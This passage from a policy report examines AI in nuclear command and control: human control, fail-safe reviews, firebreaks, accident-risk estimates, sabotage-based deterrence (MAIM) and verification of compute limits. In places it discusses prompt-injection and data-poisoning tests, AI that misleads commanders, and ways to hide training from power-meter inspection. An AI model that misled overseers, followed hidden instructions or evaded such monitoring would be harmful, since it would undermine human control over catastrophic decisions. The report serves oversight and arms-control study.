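States have no agreed definition of "meaningful human control", which they have debated mostly in diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 UN report on those talks found that states want operators to have enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law. States also want operators to be able to use their own judgement, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system. The last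 two abilities, changing the mission and stopping the system, are hard to apply to a ballistic missile because nobody can recall it, so nearly all control over nuclear weapons has to come before launch.

Governments also disagree about how much control they want. The United States requires a human in the loop for critical nuclear actions but not for the use of autonomous weapons. Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. France emphasises responsibility, and its defence ethics committee wants clear chains of people accountable for command and execution, whatever the software does.

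Russia considers it inappropriate even to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. But the commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", partly because the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks was not yet fully understood. The word "currently" makes this much weaker than a promise. China has not explained what it means by human control, and Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces by late 2025.

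Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments feared it would legitimise a *human* decision to use nuclear weapons. This objection led the United States to drop the human control pledge from its 2023 Political Declaration while seeking other states' endorsement.

### From sensor data to launch order

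The table follows an American decision through the stages described at the start of the report.

| Stage and people | What they must know | What they must be able to question | What they must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data: duty officers | Whether software filtered or labelled the data | The label, by looking at the original readings | A false alarm, before it reaches commanders as a confirmed one |
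| Assessment: NORAD commander | Whether the sources are truly independent, and whether AI wrote any of the intelligence | The conclusion, by calling the sensor sites | A high-confidence warning based on one faulty source |
| Options: planners and advisers | Which goals and assumptions the software used, and what it left out | The ranking and the damage estimates | A badly founded option, before the president sees it |
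| Decision: the president | How certain the warning is, and how long he can safely wait | His advisers, who must be able to explain the evidence | The whole process, by deciding to wait |
| Order: command centre and launch crews | Whether the order is authentic | Codes that do not match | A launch without a valid order |

The requirement in the first row is harder to meet than it looks. Software that reduces thousands of infrared readings to "missile, 94 percent" saves time, but an officer can check the label only if the system keeps the readings and displays them in a form people can interpret. The officer also needs regular practice at reading them, but good software reduces the day-to-day need to do so. The 94 percent figure is informative only if about 94 in 100 such labels are correct, and nobody can establish that for real attacks.

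By the second stage, a commander may be relying on AI that other organisations used. In September, Shanahan (2026) said in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias.

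A president with 15 minutes to decide cannot examine planning software. His advisers can tell him what it tends to get wrong only if someone tested it months earlier, so much of his control depends on work officials did before the crisis. After he decides, his subordinates can stop an invalid order but have no authority to veto a valid one they think unwise, because the "always" half of the always/never rule requires them to carry it out. Most safeguards against bad information therefore have to work before the president decides.

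### Finding out where AI is in use

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that cover AI. In earlier reviews, reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions and that engineers could test the technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions.

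Each government would appoint its own reviewers, who would need security clearances and knowledge of both advanced AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The reviews would cost very little compared with modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If reviewers found that a programme was not ready, the delay would be a bigger drawback than the expense.

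A review describes a system at one moment, and a supplier might replace the model a few months later. Governments could therefore require a new review after each major software change as well as at fixed intervals. They could still ignore the findings, and the public would probably never know. Even so, reviews look like the best place to start, because a government can order one without waiting for its rivals and can't sensibly choose other safeguards until it knows where AI is in use.

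The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard way to judge each use. It treats a model that simulates ageing warheads as less risky than one that interprets warning data, and would apply stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation. The framework would include three kinds of test:

- how often a model makes things up under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data like those it would meet in service
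- how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators respond to deliberate attacks, such as corrupted training data or hidden instructions in the text it reads

Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would then apply it. Under the memo, DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint Pentagon and Energy Department body that approves military requirements and trade-offs for the nuclear arsenal. The council's current members know nuclear policy and weapons production well, but none is a specialist AI body.

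The tests would need classified data, secure computers and many hours of experienced officers' time. They would be worth the expense, because the assessments that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act could miss nuclear tools with fewer than 500 users. A more serious problem is that the organisations applying the framework also want the tools. Strategic Command hopes AI will speed up its work, and the AI office exists partly to promote AI in the armed forces. An outside body should probably be able to reject systems that these organisations have approved.

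### Firebreaks and independent warning channels

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. One simple design would be a one-way data link. Warning software could send its assessment to a screen but nothing to the equipment that raises alert levels or transmits orders, so a person would have to start the next step by hand.

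Building the barrier outside the AI model would be safer than relying on instructions inside it. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks. An external barrier would require the armed forces and their contractors to keep apart some networks that the Pentagon wants to connect, and they would lose some speed.

A firebreak does not protect against software that misleads people without taking any action itself. It would not have prevented the bomber alert of June 1980, which a person ordered after reading a faulty display. Su and colleagues suggest a related fail-safe, a shutdown mechanism like the one AI companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit for models whose risks become intolerable. Switching off a warning tool during a nuclear crisis could deprive staff of some information when they most need it, so they would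 need a fallback they had already practised using.

Independent warning channels address misleading information more directly. With AI, the two-sensor rule must also cover software, so that no single model, training dataset or supplier can affect every channel. One practical version would keep at least one channel free of machine learning and let officers compare its results with the AI's.

Requiring two channels to agree takes extra sensors and staff, and it also makes missing an attack more likely. If each channel detects 99 percent of attacks and they fail independently, both will detect only about 98 percent, so the chance of missing an attack roughly doubles. A country that fears a surprise attack may not accept that risk. Poorer nuclear powers may also lack a second sensor network, and a missile from a neighbouring country may arrive before a second source can report.

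### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes judging a command system by its results, an approach taken from the regulation of civilian reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates it with a parachute. A regulator can require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without saying whether a ripcord or an automatic device should open it. Similarly, states could agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch and each choose their own mix of people, AI and older technology. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping that risk below 1 in 10 million a year.

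The commission decided in 1986 that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The proposed limit for nuclear launches is only ten times stricter, although a nuclear war could do far more damage than a reactor accident.

If the chance of an accident is *p* each year and stays constant, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

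With *p* at 1 in 10 million and *n* at 50, the answer is 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. Saltini and Pan want every nuclear-armed state to meet the limit, so the last column gives the combined risk from nine states.

| Annual chance in each state | One state, 50 years | Nine states, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (proposed limit) | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |
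| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 99% |

A limit is attractive because an annual risk that sounds small can become very large over a few decades, as the lower rows show. But nobody knows which row describes the world today. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a worldwide rate above roughly 4 percent a year. By the same method, observers would have to watch an unchanged system for 30 million years to show that one state met the proposed limit.

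Engineers therefore have to estimate the risk from its parts. Saltini and Pan suggest an event tree, a diagram that begins with a failure and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. Suppose that AI invents a convincing threat once every ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, operators who check the source data miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders who receive the false warning order a launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives

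0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year

These invented numbers come to exactly 1 in 10 million, so this one type of failure would use up the entire allowance.

Some parts of human control can be tested. If operators caught the error in all of 300 realistic exercises, researchers could be 95 percent confident that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 such errors. But no exercise can show how often a president who believes that missiles are on their way would launch, because everyone in an exercise knows that the missiles aren't real.

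The multiplication also assumes that each safeguard works as well after the previous one has failed. If the operators' screens use data from the same model that misled the backup systems, the operators might miss the error half the time instead of 1 time in 100. The risk then rises fifty-fold, to 1 in 200,000 a year. The yearly risk also depends on the number of false alarms. At the Cold War rate of nearly three a week, keeping the risk to 1 in 10 million a year would require each alarm to have at most about a 1 in 1.5 billion chance of ending in a launch.

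An annual limit has two further weaknesses. Most of the danger probably comes in a few days of crisis, which an average over calm years would hide. The limit also covers only launches that should not happen, so a system that could never launch would satisfy it. No nuclear power would accept such a system, so governments would want a second limit on failures to carry out a genuine order, and this would conflict with the first.

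Saltini and Pan accept that estimates of this kind handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying is still worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. They are probably right, since an event tree can show that two safeguards share a weakness, or that one change cuts the risk more than another, even if the final figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand. But that figure would not prove that a system is safe.

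### Reports, labels and audits

Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. Independent auditors would check that the officials follow best practice. In the United States, the reports could go to the defence committees in Congress, and staff with security clearances from the Government Accountability Office or the Pentagon's inspector general could do the audits.

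Shanahan proposes a simpler form of disclosure, in which American leaders would require an explicit statement whenever generative AI contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would take almost no effort and would address the problem in the false report about the Chinese ship, where a standard format hid the chatbot's role. The label would have to stay attached when another office used the material in its own report. Readers might stop noticing the label if nearly every document carried it, so it would be more useful to state what the AI did, such as translating a message, summarising a file or judging what a cargo was.

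Militaries will object that detailed reports would show enemies where to attack. That justifies classifying the technical details, but not keeping them from cleared auditors. The proposal is weakest in countries where no institution is independent enough to do an audit. A Chinese or Russian report could be accurate, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

### Moving away from launch on warning

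The safeguards so far are meant to make warnings more reliable. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make a false warning less dangerous. A leader who plans to wait for nuclear explosions on the ground before retaliating can be wrong about a radar track without starting a war. Waiting also weakens the military case for using AI in warning and planning, because saving three minutes matters much less to a leader who isn't trying to launch within fifteen.

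An American president could make this change by revising his guidance to military planners. He would have to accept that an attack might destroy the country's roughly 400 silo-based missiles before they could be launched, and rely on submarines and on communications that still worked afterwards. A state that doubts its second strike could lose its whole deterrent by making the same change. Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to these postures more firmly, despite experts' long debate about their dangers. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

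States may find it easier to agree on a more modest step, keeping the option to launch early but promising not to use it when the warning depends on AI alone. Su and colleagues think that shared concern about launch decisions based on AI-generated inputs could provide an opening for talks. Such a promise would be less effective than waiting, and a president might not know that a warning depended on AI unless the labels and independent channels were already in place.

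### The Rome appeal

The best-known call for such measures in 2026 came from a meeting of Nobel laureates, former leaders, religious figures and AI experts. They met at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, on 14 and 15 July and finished at Rome's City Hall on 16 July. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports more than 200 participants. They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed it. Paoline's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* lists disarmament, the responsible development and use of AI, and governance among the declaration's six principles.

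Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that signatories to the call want an international treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. The word "reckless" might make governments more willing to sign, but every government would describe its own use of AI as careful. To have any effect, the treaty would need to specify forbidden uses or required safeguards. For example, it could ban AI that can transmit a launch order or require one warning channel without machine learning.

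Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account from the scientists' disarmament organisation, describes a recurring debate about what meaningful human control could be when AI affects the integrity of the information itself. The physicist David Gross, one of the laureates, said that the declaration's suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before. The assembly's main contribution is probably public pressure and contact between people who rarely meet. A panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems, for example, included Jason Pruet of OpenAI as well as arms control specialists.

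### SIPRI's pathways and what a rival could verify

Su and colleagues think principles are not enough on their own, and propose practical steps. Nuclear-armed states could first identify which features of AI they find destabilising and how these might affect each function of nuclear command. Domestic regulators could set stricter safety standards for riskier uses of AI, as the EU's AI Act does for civilian systems. States could also improve their crisis hotlines and continue the discussion in existing forums, including the summits on responsible military AI.

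One concrete near-term proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Its proponents believe no such system is in operation yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear system as conventional. It would also threaten Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which Russia has given no sign of abandoning, and it would not cover the use of AI in warning and decision support.

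They also suggest agreements about behaviour, modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A modern version might limit how closely uncrewed vessels could approach missile submarines. Such rules are easier to verify because the other side can observe a violation without inspecting any software. Even this would be difficult under water, however, and a navy might not want to reveal that it had detected an uncrewed vessel.

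Software inside a command centre is much harder to check. Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Their own numerical limit has the same problem, because each state would calculate its risk from secret data. A rival can count a state's early-warning satellites and radars to judge whether it has two kinds of sensor, but can't tell whether a single model interprets the data from both.

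Shared test standards might help a little. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, points out that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public. Governments could cite them in an agreement more easily than they could discuss classified programmes. Two rivals could agree to test any AI used in missile warning against the same published standard and announce that it had passed. Neither could confirm that the other had tested the version it uses, but a defector or a leak might expose a false announcement.

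Perry World House also argues that critics overstate the problem of AI changing too fast for agreements to keep up, because militaries adopt new technology slowly. This seems right for certified nuclear systems, but less convincing for the chatbots the Pentagon offered to three million staff in 2026, which can affect nuclear decisions through ordinary intelligence reports.

Rivals can also observe each other's personnel instead of inspecting software. For about three weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado and monitored shared data on missile launches, without either country having to reveal its code. Both governments worried that the year 2000 computer bug might cause a false alarm. A similar centre today could let officers compare warnings and ask questions while an AI error was still unfolding, though each side would control what it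 shared. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

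## Can nuclear institutions serve as a model for governing AI?

Governments could probably borrow some nuclear methods to govern AI, especially for inspecting large computing sites. But none of the four best-known designs would work if governments copied it whole, because each depended on something that AI lacks, such as a scarce material that inspectors can weigh or an attack that everyone would recognise. The designs also deal mainly with who may build powerful AI, so they would do little about an ordinary chatbot that misleads an intelligence officer. That problem calls for the safeguards in the previous section.

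### What researchers take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works, then checked their reference lists for more. She left out works that made no recommendations, mentioned the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, or proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI in military decision support.

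People who think nuclear history is irrelevant to AI rarely write papers about its lessons, so we can't use the 43 works reviewed to estimate how many experts accept the comparison.

Many authors draw the lesson that governments should control the physical inputs to AI, above all chips, because software is so hard to monitor. Others warn against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The most optimistic authors write about domestic safety rules, and would require AI developers to prove in advance that their risks fall below a set limit, as nuclear operators must.

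Researchers disagree about the value of secrecy. In the late 1930s, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. He concludes that a laboratory can't leave safety work until just before it builds powerful AI and rely on a secret lead to give it time. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, arguing that secrecy damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

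They also disagree about verification. Most stress how hard it would be, but Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods early. He has since co-written two of the technical studies discussed below, so those studies are not fully independent support for his view.

Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. People can use it to borrow concepts, learn from past mistakes and discuss radical proposals more easily. She is probably right, but a government that wants to build an institution also needs to know which parts of the nuclear model would work for AI.

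### International ownership: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and would be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the authority was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it refused to give up its UN veto over punishments for violations. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that concludes Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other historians also blame excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

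In the AI version, an international body would hold a monopoly over the largest computing clusters and train the most capable models itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024, but accepted that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

The nuclear analogy fails first on ownership. In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb and could have handed them over to an international authority. Private companies own most frontier AI models and the computing clusters that train them, so governments would first have to buy or seize them. The clusters also serve paying customers, whereas no civilian industry depended on enriched uranium in 1946. Nor could governments transfer exclusive control of models whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

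A new body to govern AI would face much the same political problem as nuclear control. Rivals would have to trust the leading country, which would keep its advantage until the body was working. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure other countries if it were about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave. But a rival could not tell which specification a secret model followed, so the reassurance would still depend on some form of inspection.

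### Inspection: an IAEA for AI

Under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its civilian nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with their own measurements, seals and cameras. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed a similar body for the most advanced AI. Hatz finds that the IAEA is often used as a model for AI institutions, and that most writers who discuss it also stress its limits.

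A draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have states accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The draft cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment warns that "fissile material is not compute". A model's danger depends on its data, training methods and design as well as on compute, so inspectors would have no fixed quantity to look for.

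The IAEA's compulsory inspections mainly cover states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, where the leading developers are, so it would need more access to the superpowers than the IAEA has ever had.

Enforcement might be harder still. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. A large training run can finish in a few months, so if an AI agency relied on the same procedure, the model could easily be complete before the Security Council responded.

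### Access for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Panda describes the NPT as a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, subject to inspection. The states that already had nuclear weapons promise to work towards disarmament.

Hatz describes two proposals that adapt nuclear institutions to AI. Under O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other inputs from non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a system for sharing the benefits.

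The main weakness of these proposals is the reward they offer, which is access to AI models. A power reactor and a bomb are different objects, and inspectors can check whether fuel has gone missing. But a country that receives a frontier model for its hospitals can also use it in its army, and inspectors would have no missing material to detect. Many countries can also download capable models for free, so they have less reason to promise anything in return for access.

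Chips would be a better reward because nobody can download them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could rely less on bans on whole countries. American companies might then earn more without helping foreign armed forces. A supplier could also refuse to sell replacement chips to a buyer that cheated, but this would work only until the buyer found another source or could manage with its old chips.

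The treaty also needed a rule about who could keep nuclear weapons, and it allowed only countries that had tested one before 1967 to do so. Nobody has an equally simple rule for AI. Panda expects it to be hard to satisfy the countries that have advanced AI, the countries that nearly have it and the rest. The countries without it have good reason to be suspicious, because they have seen the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm.

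Boudreaux and colleagues add that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would still be able to retaliate. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival project that threatened to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

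1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals. It might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control.
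4. Rivals can disrupt such a project, because it needs huge data centres and a fragile chip supply chain, and most laboratories have weak security.
5. They will therefore threaten sabotage, and the threat will discourage bids for dominance. It will be more stable if states explain what would provoke them and agree on ways to check.

A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why an AI race lacks the stability of a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a first strike costs *I* to launch and has a chance *π* of disarming the enemy. The attacker gains *V* if it works and suffers damage *D* if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only when

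*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] ÷ *π*

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 910. Forces that can survive an attack lower its chance of success, which makes attacking pointless for almost any prize. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. Its conclusion that waiting makes nobody safer in such a race depends heavily on that assumption.

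Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the fear of sabotage to discourage racing, but a rival can only sabotage a project that it notices. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that Washington might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Data centres are easier to watch than algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spying to monitor a project is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it.

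*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development altogether, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It finds that the biggest problem is the red line, the step that would trigger an attack. Companies can automate AI research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify sabotage. By the time AI systems do all the work, rivals may have very little time left to act. The technologists' July warning about automating AI research makes this concern less remote. MIRI also sees a circular argument, because states would need inspections to know when to attack but would have to threaten an attack to get the inspections.

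MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of its potential targets. In a few tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players slowed each other's projects through sabotage but did not stop them.

**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that an American lead in AI was less dangerous than risking nuclear retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons,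 and that trying to maintain such threats could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that better cybersecurity, which almost everyone wants, could make MAIM more dangerous. If laboratories learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

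Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think the proposal shouldn't be judged by the standards of MAD, because sabotage stops a project in advance and doesn't depend on surviving an attack or proving who was responsible. They expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They argue that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also see deterrence as a realistic way to get rivals to accept verification.

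Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that the AI race is dangerous with or without their proposal, but this doesn't show that threats of sabotage would make it safer. They defend vague red lines by noting that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never defined which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But the same vague threat might also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, and MAIM depends on China being willing to do so.

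Their closest historical comparison is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Iran had none to retaliate with, yet the dispute still helped cause the 2026 NPT review conference to fail.

Mazarr's alternative relies on resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its systems so that an attack achieved little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue for an AI industry that can survive attacks. Resilience is closer to what made MAD stable, because each side's forces could survive a first strike. But it would work badly if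 superintelligence arrives faster than Mazarr expects, since well-protected projects would be harder to stop.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists the lack of a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI systems as a significant gap. Such a strategy would aim to prevent the attacks on which MAIM depends.

### Checking a limit on training

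MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States would need to know who had the chips and how they were being used, whether they deterred violations or punished them through a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the monitoring into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking how supervised chips are used.

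New AI chips are the easiest to count, because few companies can make them. Only three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, but it searched only for large sites. If 1 percent of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not trace to an owner went missing, they could fill four data centres of 10,000 chips each.

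Baker and colleagues propose using six kinds of evidence to check data centres that a state has declared, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records made by the chips | Which programs the chips ran | The supplier may have built in a backdoor, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
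| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Computing that the operator has not declared | Inspectors need their own trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared work | Other countries can't easily check it |

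In a rerun, inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments of a declared training run on their own computers and compare the results. If an operator had falsified 5 percent of the segments, a sample of 60 would include at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. The operator could still do secret work on other chips, so inspectors would also want to measure the site's total power use.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. But Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the chip records, network taps and sensors until these have had much more research and testing.

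*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) offers some of the best recent evidence that power meters could help inspectors detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the researchers' software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide them. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, and an inspector could attach it outside the operator's equipment.

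The false-alarm rate in that test was 1 percent for each five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so one innocent data centre would cause about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore tested a stricter rule based on a whole day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, an agency watching 1,000 sites would have about one false alarm a day to investigate, which seems manageable.

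Researchers tried eight ways of hiding training from the software, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle evaded it. This variation hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long rule still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. It also made learning less efficient. In small experiments, the operator needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

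Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. It also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other computing work with a similar rhythm would trigger it. Inspectors would need the other kinds of evidence to tell the two apart.

### Cheaper training and hidden sites

Power meters only help at sites that are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would fail first as training gets cheaper. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

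A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed would take just under five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same abilities by a factor of ten, 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, using about one megawatt. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 chips would probably have been too small for satellites to find reliably.

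A state could also split one large training run across several ordinary-looking data centres, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. Inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would hamper training more than everyday use of a finished model. But this assumes that developers will keep training models in roughly the current way.

Lowering the legal threshold as methods improve would not solve the problem, because inspectors would have to find even smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips is more promising. If every new chip went to a registered site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year of delay would make that search harder, because factories would keep producing untracked chips.

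Koopmanschap and Barten think controlling the chips at registered sites would be technically possible, because inspectors could cut off the power as a last resort. They leave out the politics, which could be the greater obstacle. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to let foreign inspectors turn off a data centre that their armed forces use.

### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

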